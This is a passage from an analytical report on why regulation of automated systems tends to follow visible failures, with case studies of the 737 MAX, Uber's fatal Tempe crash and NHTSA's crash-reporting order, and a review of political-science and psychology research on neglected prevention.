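Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling a stabiliser that moved by itself. On 3 December 2018 its engineers estimated that if Boeing left the software unchanged, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which they expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. They assumed that one crew in a hundred would fail to cope with a false activation.

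The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix. The short-term risk was less alarming than the figure of 15 crashes, which makes the decision easier to defend. If each of 4,800 aircraft flies for 30 years, 15 crashes amount to about one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. At that rate, the roughly 350 MAX aircraft then flying would have had about a 2% chance of another crash over seven months, which was roughly the wait for new software.

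The estimate's weak point was its assumption that only one crew in a hundred would fail to handle a false activation. Two crews had faced one on the Lion Air aircraft. The first landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and the second died in the crash the next day. Two flights are too few to establish a failure rate, but they gave no support for one in a hundred. The Ethiopian crash came 14 weeks after the estimate, which the public did not see until a congressional hearing a year after it was made.

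### The 2020 certification law and what came after

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash, after most other countries had done so. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once per event and never overpower the pilots.

A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. The agency may not delegate decisions on new safety-critical features until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command. The law also created penalties for interfering with employees who do the FAA's work.

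There is some evidence that the law helped. An expert panel it required reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit in ways that gave managers fewer chances to retaliate against those employees, though they could still do so through pay and layoffs. Congress had also set a deadline of December 2022 for newly certified airliners to have modern cockpit alert systems, but it weakened this provision by waiving the deadline for two delayed versions of the MAX in return for other safety improvements.

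On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but can't make rules, blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and found that the FAA had failed to deal with repeated defects in Boeing's record-keeping. The accident is weak evidence about the 2020 law's main reforms, because they concern how the FAA approves designs and this was a factory error. But Boeing's factories had been under extra scrutiny since 2019, and neither the FAA nor Boeing had corrected the problem.

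The FAA reacted much faster this time. It grounded similar aircraft the next day and capped Boeing's production. It had taken back the final inspection of each new MAX in 2019, and it let Boeing resume part of that work in September 2025.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Cars with automated driving systems have never needed the kind of approval that aircraft need. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it later finds a defect. Google began testing automated cars on public roads in 2009. In March 2016 the engineer Missy Cummings told a Senate committee that the technology was not ready for wide use and that somebody would die.

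On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at 45 miles per hour and was about 110 metres away. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it never identified that she was crossing. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

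The software in Uber's self-driving SUV identified a bicycle in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had ruled out emergency braking once a collision was unavoidable. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking. The remaining safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking down at her phone until about a second before impact. Uber had cut its operators from two per car to one five months earlier, Streetsblog USA reports.

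The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors. Uber had moved cars to Arizona in December 2016, after California insisted on a permit. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 crashes and other incidents before the Tempe crash, most of them minor, and that Arizona officials told investigators they had collected no safety information from the companies. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

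### The federal crash-reporting order

In November 2019 the NTSB asked federal regulators to review automated vehicles before companies tested them on public roads (CollisionWeek, *NTSB Says ‘Inadequate Safety Culture’ Contributed to Uber Automated Test Vehicle Crash*, 2019). NHTSA, which had issued only voluntary guidance, did not introduce such a review. In June 2021 it took a smaller step and ordered 108 companies (FreightWaves, *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*) to report crashes. The order covers fully automated systems and "Level 2" systems, which steer and brake while a human driver supervises.

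NHTSA already had the legal power to demand reports from manufacturers, so it could have issued the order the week after Herzberg's death, or years before. A new administration had taken office in January 2021, and there had also been a series of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, so the Tempe crash was at most one reason among several for the order.

The agency has amended the order three times. At first companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, they have five days to report a crash if anyone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. For fully automated cars, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle has to be towed, and companies must report most lesser crashes by the middle of the following month. Companies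 that don't comply face fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million.

Consumer Reports criticised the 2025 version of the order because it no longer requires companies to report a Level 2 crash when the only reason to report it is that the car needed towing. NHTSA kept the order unchanged and defended its choices in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It argued that minor collisions seldom yield useful information, that reporting near misses would burden companies, and that the reports it already receives have informed numerous investigations.

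Leaving out near misses makes some safety problems harder for NHTSA to detect, even though the case against requiring reports of minor incidents is reasonable. In July 2026 NHTSA's head told companies to deal with a "clear pattern" of automated cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Waymo's cars had also repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Such events don't count as crashes unless something is hit, so NHTSA has to learn of them from complaints, the press or its own inquiries.

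The current order expires in April 2028, but NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation. The agency also wants to set tests of how automated cars behave on the road and to finish those rules before the president's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). It is also removing requirements written for human drivers, such as the one for a brake pedal.

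### Deaths, cost and blame

| Entry | Power grid | 737 MAX | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 1995 (FirstEnergy's control system) | May 2017 | 2009 (first road tests) |
| First documented warning | December 1997, from NERC's panel | 2012, in Boeing's simulator | March 2016, in the Senate |
| Visible failure | August 2003 | October 2018 and March 2019 | March 2018 |
| First binding independent oversight | June 2007 | Before deployment; stricter law in December 2020 | General recall powers from the start; crash reports from June 2021 |
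| Present state | In force | In force | In force until 2028; permanent rule planned |
| Oversight lag from deployment | 12 years | None | 12 years, to the reporting order |
| Oversight lag from first warning | 9½ years | None | 5 years 3 months, to the reporting order |
| From visible failure to new rules | 3 years 10 months | 2 years 2 months | 3 years 3 months |

The MAX crashes killed by far the most people and produced new rules soonest. Otherwise, neither deaths nor cost explains much about the speed of the response. A binding order came a little over three years after Herzberg's death. The response to the 2003 blackout was the slowest of the three, although the blackout did billions of dollars of damage and epidemiologists later linked it to about 90 extra deaths in New York City.

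How clearly a failure can be attributed to the automation explains more than the death toll does, at least for emergency action. The Lion Air crash killed more people than the Ethiopian one, but Boeing could point to the airline's maintenance and the crew, and the MAX kept flying. After the Ethiopian crash, satellite data showed a similar flight path, and regulators grounded the aircraft within days. A second crash would have alarmed them anyway, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attribution. In Tempe, officials could blame a distracted operator rather than the software.

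Lasting rules depended largely on who had to act. Investigators had identified FirstEnergy's main failings by November 2003, but binding standards required an act of Congress, and the proposal stalled because it was part of a bill that senators opposed for other reasons. NHTSA already had the power it needed but waited more than three years to use it.

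## Why do warnings so rarely produce oversight before a failure?

In most of the cases so far, as with NHTSA, somebody had a warning and somebody had the power to act, but little changed until the failure. Political scientists, sociologists and psychologists have offered several explanations for this delay. Most come from studies of floods, spacecraft and factories rather than software, so they sometimes fit automated systems only loosely.

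### Voters and disaster spending

Politicians may neglect prevention because voters don't reward it. The best-known evidence comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which compared how more than 3,000 US counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with how much federal disaster money they had received. The study separated relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning, and added up each kind over the three years before an election.

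Simply comparing one county with another would mislead, because places that flood often may also have different politics. Healy and Malhotra therefore estimated an equation of this form for the share of the vote that went to the president's party:

vote share = county effect + year effect + b₁ × damage + b₂ × relief + b₃ × preparedness + b₄ × previous vote share

The county effect absorbs whatever stays the same about a county, and the year effect absorbs whatever influences the whole country that year, such as an unpopular president. The remaining terms test whether the president's party did unusually well in a county that had received an unusual amount of money.

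Increasing relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Relief won votes only when it went to individuals, such as a cheque to a farmer, and not when it paid to clear debris for a whole town.

Healy and Malhotra estimate that preparedness spending prevented far more damage than it cost, even though it won no votes. A 1% increase in this spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the increase saved about $49.4 million and cost only $6.7 million, or $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar within a single cycle. Because flood walls keep working after that, Healy and Malhotra added the benefits of later cycles, discounted for 4% annual interest and 6%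 annual wear. Each four-year cycle's benefit is then worth about a third less than the last, and the total is about $15 per dollar spent.

The $15 figure is imprecise, since the margin of error on the 0.105% estimate alone implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. It is also an average over past projects, and the next project might save less than the ones the government chose first. But even $3 would be a good return, yet between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

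The reason voters behaved this way is less clear. Relief in the final year before an election had about the same effect as relief over all three years, so voters weren't just forgetting the earlier money. They also ignored projects that a president had started and finished within one term, even though it should have been easy to see who deserved the credit. Voters may never have heard of the projects, but Healy and Malhotra could not check this because they could not measure news coverage.

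Publicity may matter. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the vote for the Democrats, who held the presidency, held up 1.9% better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways.

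### Can it be rational to punish prevention?

In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) reach a similar result without assuming that voters are ignorant or shortsighted. In their mathematical model, voters don't know politicians' motives. Voters are certain that the government spends too little on preventing disasters, yet they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

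A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose 20 of every 100 politicians are corrupt and always ask for a large flood-defence budget so they can steer the contracts to friends. The other 80 are honest and ask only if the danger is real, which is the case for 24 of them. Voters can't judge the danger themselves. Of the 44 politicians they see asking for money, 20, or about 45%, are corrupt, while everyone who doesn't ask is honest. A voter who dislikes corruption should therefore vote against those who ask. Honest politicians who want to keep their jobs will then stop asking even if the danger is real, which makes a request for money look even more suspicious.

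*Who Do You Trust?* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2023) tested part of this reasoning in a laboratory game. Citizens could pay to prevent a disaster, but only a leader knew the true cost, and the leader could exaggerate it. When the rules let leaders profit from overpayment, citizens trusted them less and contributed less.

Oversight could arouse the same suspicion. A regulator that asks for more inspectors to examine a program that has never visibly failed may seem to just want a bigger budget. But this distrust may be weaker outside the laboratory. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked Americans to rate ten reasons for putting relief ahead of prevention, and the risk of corruption was less persuasive than several others.

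### Do voters really oppose prevention?

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short dispute the idea that the public doesn't care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said the government should put prevention first and 20% said relief. They also described a hypothetical governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. A second survey in 2023, when people were less preoccupied with COVID-19, again found a strong preference for prevention.

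People can express support in a survey without committing to anything, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 general-election referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which state legislatures had asked voters to approve disaster prevention measures. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects over a similar period. The sample is small, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster, when it was easier to win support for prevention.

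In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide a $100 million budget between disaster preparation and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparation. The article tries to explain why many people are reluctant to invest in preparation, but Gilens and colleagues cite the same figure as a sign of support, because the share actually spent on preparation is far smaller. Respondents who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave about $5 million more to preparation.

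Politicians may be misjudging how much voters want prevention. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who found that voters wanted more money for both preparedness and relief. Legislators responded to what they thought voters wanted, but were still more willing to spend on relief.

The surveys and the election results are compatible, because researchers told survey respondents what the governor had spent, which voters in a real election are rarely told. The researchers also assured respondents that the extra money went on prevention, which removed the doubt at the centre of Gailmard and Patty's model. The most likely explanation is that most voters favour prevention in principle but seldom learn who provided it, so politicians get little credit for it. A politician who sets up a good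 inspectorate for welfare software would probably have the same problem, although none of these studies covered oversight of software.

### Legislators and the fire alarm

Even legislators who want to keep watch on the government have to decide how to use their time. The classic account is *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which introduced the terms police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that the US Congress was supervising federal agencies in a way that took less of its own time, though other scholars had accused it of neglecting that duty. Congress gave citizens and interest groups rights to information, hearings and lawsuits, and waited for them to complain.

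Relying on complaints has clear advantages for legislators. Police patrols spend many hours on agencies that have done nothing wrong, while a complaint identifies a particular problem and somebody who cares about it. The people who complain also do most of the work of finding the problem. Laws are often vague about what an agency should do, so a complaint can show legislators a violation they would not have recognised. A legislator can also expect thanks for fixing a voter's problem, but probably not for reading audit reports.

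Some evidence supports this account. Elaine Kamarck of the Brookings Institution finds that Congress still reacts to scandals but has become less willing to monitor agencies in advance, according to LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?*. Oversight can be useful, though. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* examined over 14,000 infractions by federal agencies and found that those that became the subject of a congressional hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur. But the whole legislature benefits from hearings that individual members have to prepare. The political scientist Morris Ogul noted in 1976 that members of Congress wanted more oversight overall but had individual reasons to leave it to someone else.

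Fire-alarm oversight depends on people noticing that a system has harmed them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) points out that people may not know an automated system is making decisions about them. Even if they do, they may be unable to tell whether a decision is wrong or just unwelcome. Robodebt's victims each had a letter naming a sum, but they could not tell from it that thousands of others had received bills from the same faulty formula. In such cases, a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that a system is working properly, although a legislator may take it as a sign that all is well.

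Legislators may also find it hard to believe the complaints that do reach them. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, summarises three reasons why a legislature might trust an outside informant: informing takes money or effort, lying carries a penalty, or the informant is known to want the same thing as the legislature. A person disputing a welfare debt has an obvious reason to lie and no reputation in the legislature to protect. Going to court costs enough to make a complaint convincing, but few people with small debts can afford it.

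*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) describes two other ways alarms mislead. People complain when an agency wrongly refuses them a benefit but not when it wrongly grants one, so complaints reveal only some errors, and an agency that wants to avoid complaints may become too generous. Groups with extreme views may also complain so often that overseers stop listening. Cameron and Gordon's own model concerns elections, in which an incumbent's opponent has a strong incentive to expose failures. They conclude that such alarms can inform voters well, but only if voters can check them with almost no effort. Voters would find it very hard to check a claim that a secret formula contains an error.

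The fire-alarm theory explains the welfare cases better than the other cases. It explains little about NHTSA, which needed no new law, or about the SEC, whose staff inspected the exchanges' computers for two decades. Joel Aberbach (1990), in *Keeping a Watchful Eye*, documented a marked rise in congressional oversight during the 1970s, so legislators' reluctance to look for problems before anyone complains can change. For some kinds of harm, waiting for complaints may be efficient.

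### Who pays for oversight, and who benefits

Oversight often costs a few organisations a great deal and benefits many people slightly. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups usually organise better. Suppose a new audit rule would cost each of ten companies £1 million a year and save five million people £10 each. The rule would save the public £50 million and cost the companies £10 million. But each company has good reason to hire a lobbyist, while hardly anyone would write a letter to save £10, especially as they would get the money anyway if others wrote.

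The companies also know more. In Bawn's model, an organised group has the expertise to understand at once what a proposed regulation would do, while an unorganised group has to spend resources to find out. Groups with resources can also affect what happens after an alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) stress that rights to complain don't correct an agency by themselves, because individual legislators still have to decide to intervene. They argue that interest groups subsidise this work, for instance by supplying information. If that is right, a legislator will find it much easier to take up a grievance from a trade association than one from people who have no association.

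The history of Regulation SCI fits this explanation. Exchanges and other firms complained about the cost of the SEC's proposal, and the final version was narrower. But the electric grid is a counterexample, because much of the industry wanted binding reliability standards and Congress still took years to pass them. Nearly all the comment letters on the market access rule for brokers also supported its aim.

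Companies may welcome rules when they can harm one another. One careless utility can black out its neighbours, and one broker's faulty program can disrupt a market they all use. A benefits agency that wrongly demands repayment from people doesn't suffer such harm, and may even profit from the error. So the theory predicts resistance mainly where operators are safe from each other's mistakes. It fits governments less well because they have no shareholders, though they do have budgets.

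### Knowing too little, then being unable to change

David Collingridge (1980) argued in *The Social Control of Technology* that this can happen without anyone being at fault. Early in a technology's life, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

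Leaded petrol shows how hard it is to change a technology once other things depend on it. Fuel companies began adding lead in the 1920s, and carmakers then designed engines around the improved fuel. Removing the lead meant changing refineries, filling stations and cars, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for ordinary cars, stopped only in 2021. But leaded petrol doesn't show that dangers are hard to foresee early, because doctors warned about the lead at a US government conference in 1925, when few cars depended on it.

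Automated systems seem similar. Fujitsu and the Post Office argued about Horizon's errors before most branches had the software. Five years before an airline flew the 737 MAX, a Boeing test pilot judged a failure on the plane to be catastrophic. In both cases, useful information was available while the system was still fairly cheap to change. But an official in 1999 could not have known which of the many complaints about new computer systems would matter 20 years later.

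Collingridge thought societies should choose technologies that are easy to correct, and keep their options open, rather than try harder to predict. By that standard, the Post Office made a common mistake in buying faulty software, and a more serious one in having no good way to discover the faults and change course.

A related explanation is that the operator controls the evidence of a fault. Fujitsu had the error logs, and FAA specialists never had complete information about the MAX's flight software. An outsider who suspects a fault can't prove it, and the operator can truthfully say that nobody has proved one. Hidden evidence matters most in a case like Horizon, but it doesn't explain the delay in regulating the exchanges. Congress's auditors had seen the weaknesses of the SEC's voluntary programme by 2004, and the binding rule came ten years later.

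### How organisations get used to warnings

An operator can also see the evidence but no longer recognise it as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The joints were designed so that hot gas would never reach the seals. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They studied the damage, decided that a safety margin remained, and accepted the risk. More damage appeared on later flights, but the shuttle returned safely each time. By 1985, damage that would have stopped the programme in 1981 was a routine item in flight reviews.

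Vaughan concluded that managers had followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find them breaking rules to meet a schedule. In her account, the group had changed its idea of acceptable risk so gradually that no single step looked reckless. An inspector who only checked whether people followed procedure might therefore have found little wrong.

The engineers had learned less from the safe flights than they thought. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the shuttle programme. If each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be about 38%, so the record did not rule out a risk that nobody would knowingly have accepted.

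But not everyone at the company that built the boosters had grown used to the damage. In July 1985 the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in writing that a failed joint could kill the crew, and on the evening before the launch he and his colleagues argued against flying in the cold. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. Critics of Vaughan can reasonably say this looks more like pressure from above than a shared change of perception. Her book also covers only one organisation, studied after a disaster. Many others presumably tolerate small anomalies for years without a disaster, and researchers rarely study them.

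In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to rate the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same poor decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and avoided failure only by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one, and well above the one who failed. In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. They were more willing to take the risk if they knew that earlier missions had done so without harm.

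A near miss can therefore make people bolder when it should make them more careful. FirstEnergy and Knight Capital both carried on after smaller failures without looking for wider problems. The effect depends, however, on how people see the event. In later experiments, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that people became more cautious when the description of a near miss stressed how close it had come to disaster. Describing near misses this way may be a simple remedy, though it is uncertain how well results from short written scenarios apply in a control room.

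*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, by Nelson Repenning and John Sterman (2001), describes what happens when people recognise a danger but have no time to deal with it. It draws on case studies of companies that tried to improve their production and maintenance. When managers demand more output, staff can work longer or they can skip maintenance, training and testing. Skipping these tasks raises output at first, because machines don't break down on the day somebody misses an inspection, and managers conclude that the pressure was a good idea. Months later, breakdowns increase and staff spend their time on repairs, which leaves even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the capability trap.

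People who solve a crisis in such a company become heroes, while those who prevent one have no visible result to show. The same is likely true of a regulator's staff. But Repenning and Sterman also describe companies that escaped the trap by accepting lower output for a while as they caught up on maintenance, so good management can resist this tendency. Their evidence concerns problems inside firms and applies to public oversight only by analogy.

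### Disasters that people remember

People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, a tendency that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic in 1973. In one of their experiments, most people thought that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter. The opposite is true, but words are easier to recall by their first letter. Similarly, a danger that has never produced a memorable disaster will seem unlikely because people can't easily think of an example.

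Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein added a social process in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). A dramatic event gets people talking about a risk. Others take the talk as evidence that the risk is serious, and repeat it. Some who have doubts keep quiet because they don't want to seem heartless. Before long, politicians have to act. Campaigners, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, can start or speed up this process by publicising a vivid case.

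Kuran and Sunstein were mainly worried about too much regulation. One of their examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste. Public alarm there in the late 1970s helped produce an expensive national clean-up law in 1980, although they considered the evidence of harm to residents weak. But their theory can also explain too little regulation. If attention depends on a vivid case, a serious risk that is very hard to picture, such as one posed by an income-averaging formula, may get no regulation at all.

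Healy and Malhotra report, for example, that California's water department was already warning of severe floods in the Central Valley in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. Californians learned almost nothing new about their own levees from Katrina, yet in 2006 the state's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood defences, with 64% in favour. In Los Angeles County, which would gain little from most of the work, 67% voted yes.

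Healy and Malhotra also suggest that concern faded quickly in New Orleans itself. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairs to the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters ranked hurricane protection first. Concern probably fell less than these figures suggest, because the 2006 figure includes second priorities and the 2008 figure does not, and some repairs had been done by 2008.

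Personal memory of a disaster doesn't seem to lead to more preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through a disaster, or whose county had suffered heavy damage, were no keener on preparedness than anyone else. Healy and Malhotra found that ordinary disaster damage in a county did not lead to more preparedness spending there. Both results would be surprising if availability depended only on individual memory. They fit better with Kuran and Sunstein's version, in which availability depends on everyone talking about the same event.

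Reacting to a disaster can also be sensible. A first crash or wrongful arrest is evidence that such things happen, and a careful official should raise the estimated risk after one. Showing that availability influences the reaction requires an event that drew attention without adding much information. The television drama about Horizon comes close, since the High Court had ruled on the software four years earlier.

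### Telling the explanations apart

Nearly all these explanations predict that oversight will come late, so a long delay is not evidence for any one of them. They differ on when the delay will end and who will act first.

| Cause | Observation that would distinguish it | Cases that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Voters don't reward prevention | Regulators with little to fear from voters act on warnings sooner than elected politicians do | Mixed: the SEC acted early on brokers, but NHTSA waited |
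| Voters suspect the motives behind prevention | Support for early oversight rises once outsiders control how the money is spent, with no new disaster | Laboratory evidence only |
| Legislators wait for complaints | Harms of equal size get earlier oversight when victims can recognise the cause | Robodebt fits |
| Operators bear concentrated costs | Proposals stall when operators object and pass when they agree | Regulation SCI fits; the grid standards do not |
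| Nobody knows the effects in time | No specific warning exists from before the system became hard to change | Horizon and the 737 MAX do not fit |
| Operators control the evidence | Oversight soon follows a lawsuit or leak that releases the records, with no new harm | Horizon fits in part: the 2019 ruling helped, but most convictions stood until 2024 |
| Organisations get used to anomalies | Newcomers and outsiders are alarmed by records that insiders find routine | Challenger fits in part, because some insiders objected |
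| Nobody gets credit for preventing problems | Staff who agree that a danger is real still skip checks when targets tighten, and resume them when rewards change | Repenning and Sterman's companies |
| People judge risk by memorable examples | Demand for oversight jumps after a vivid event that adds little information, then fades while the risk stays the same | The Horizon drama and California's flood vote fit the jump |

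## Which failures lead to oversight, and how strong is the pattern?

The explanations above depend on the assumption that oversight usually follows a failure. But Robodebt, Horizon and the 2003 blackout are well known because something went badly wrong, so we can't use them to tell how often a failure leads to new rules, or how often new rules arrive without one. Researchers have studied less selective sets of natural disasters and mass shootings, and found a weaker pattern than the famous cases suggest.

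### The cases that nobody counts

*The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, a journal article on US oil spill law, describes a familiar pattern in which an environmental crisis prompts Congress to act. Its examples include Love Canal, the *Exxon Valdez*, and the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, which led to a US law on the public's right to know about local chemicals. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, by the historian Balleisen (2014), has a longer list, from mining accidents and cholera in the nineteenth century to London's "killer fogs" in the twentieth.

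A longer list doesn't make the evidence much stronger, because every entry comes from the same cell of this table:

| | New oversight | No new oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | *Exxon Valdez*; the 2003 blackout | Robodebt, which still had not led to a general framework by late 2026 |
| No visible failure | Detroit's 2019 policy on facial recognition; the market access rule, which came before any large failure | Most systems, which few people have heard of |

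People remember the top-left cell because it makes a good story. The bottom-right cell is probably the largest, but it is very hard to count things that didn't happen. The bottom-left cell also tends to be overlooked, since successful prevention leaves little to write about. For example, Project Impact, a federal programme begun in 1997, helped American communities and local businesses prepare for disasters. When an earthquake in 2001 did relatively little damage in Seattle, the programme's supporters gave it credit. The Bush administration ended it that same year, calling it ineffective. Birkland explains in *Lessons of Disaster* that its defenders had little firm evidence because the programme was so new.

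A hypothetical example shows how much the missing data on systems that never visibly fail matters. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 automated systems. In each country, 100 systems fail visibly over ten years, and 20 of those failures lead to new oversight. The countries differ only in how they treat the 900 systems that never visibly fail.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed systems that came under new oversight | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
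| Other systems that came under new oversight | 180 of 900 (20%) | 9 of 900 (1%) |
| Share of all new oversight that followed a failure | 20 of 200 (10%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |

A historian who collected only a country's 20 famous cases could write the same book whether a failure there made oversight 20 times as likely or had no effect on its likelihood.

In Country B, most oversight follows a failure, yet 80% of failures lead to no oversight. The old saying that safety rules are written in blood is about where rules come from, and is no reason to expect that the next accident will produce one.

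### Disasters in 85 countries

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) avoided the selection problem by including countries whether or not they had reformed anything. Under a United Nations plan adopted in 2005, governments regularly rated their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 tasks for reducing disaster risk, such as early warning and public education. For each of 85 countries, the study subtracted the average score for 2007–2011 from the average for 2011–2015.

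It then compared this change with the disasters each country suffered between 2007 and 2011, measured by the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. It divided each figure by the country's long-term average, because a flood that is routine in one place may be exceptional in another.

Countries that had an unusually bad few years of disasters did not improve their policies more than other countries, which is evidence against the idea that disasters drive reform. The relationship between disasters and improvement was very weak and slightly negative on all four measures, even after Nohrstedt and colleagues allowed for national income, starting scores and the type of disaster. But 63 of the 85 countries (74%) reported some improvement, so anyone who looked only at a country with a terrible flood would probably have found better policy a few years later and could easily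 have credited the flood.

Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses several times their long-term average. Chile's score rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase in the study, but Japan's didn't change, even though the period included the 2011 earthquake and tsunami and the meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant. Japan did replace its nuclear regulator with a more independent one in 2012, so the score is too coarse to detect reform in a single industry.

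The scores are also self-reported, and a few years may be too short a wait, since Balleisen finds that regulation after a crisis often takes a decade or more. The study is therefore good evidence that disasters don't generally improve governments' overall preparedness, but much weaker evidence about what happens to a single technology after a notorious failure.

### Mass shootings and gun laws

American gun laws allow a closer test, because each state makes its own and mass shootings occur in some states and not others. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2020) compiled more than 20,000 gun bills that state legislators introduced between 1989 and 2014, and compared states with and without a recent mass shooting.

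A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in the state where it happened by about 15% over the following year. Mass shootings account for well under 1% of American gun deaths, so each of these deaths influenced legislators far more than an ordinary homicide did. This is clear evidence that vivid events set the agenda.

In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, a mass shooting sharply increased the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions. Where Democrats controlled the legislature, the study found no significant effect on enacted laws. The Republican response makes sense if one believes that an armed bystander could have stopped the gunman. Both parties agreed that something terrible had happened, but they disagreed about its cause and therefore about how the law should change.

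Who the victims are also affects how people respond. Frey and Kirk, in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions*, used national surveys from 1987 to 2018, several of which were under way when a mass shooting occurred. Most shootings increased support for stricter gun permits only among Democrats, but school shootings increased support for gun legislation among Republicans too. Sympathy for children is a likely reason, though the surveys can't prove it.

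Even so, school shootings seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on bitterly contested issues, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to keep the other side's off the agenda. One exception came in June 2022, when Congress passed its first major gun safety law in almost 30 years, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas.

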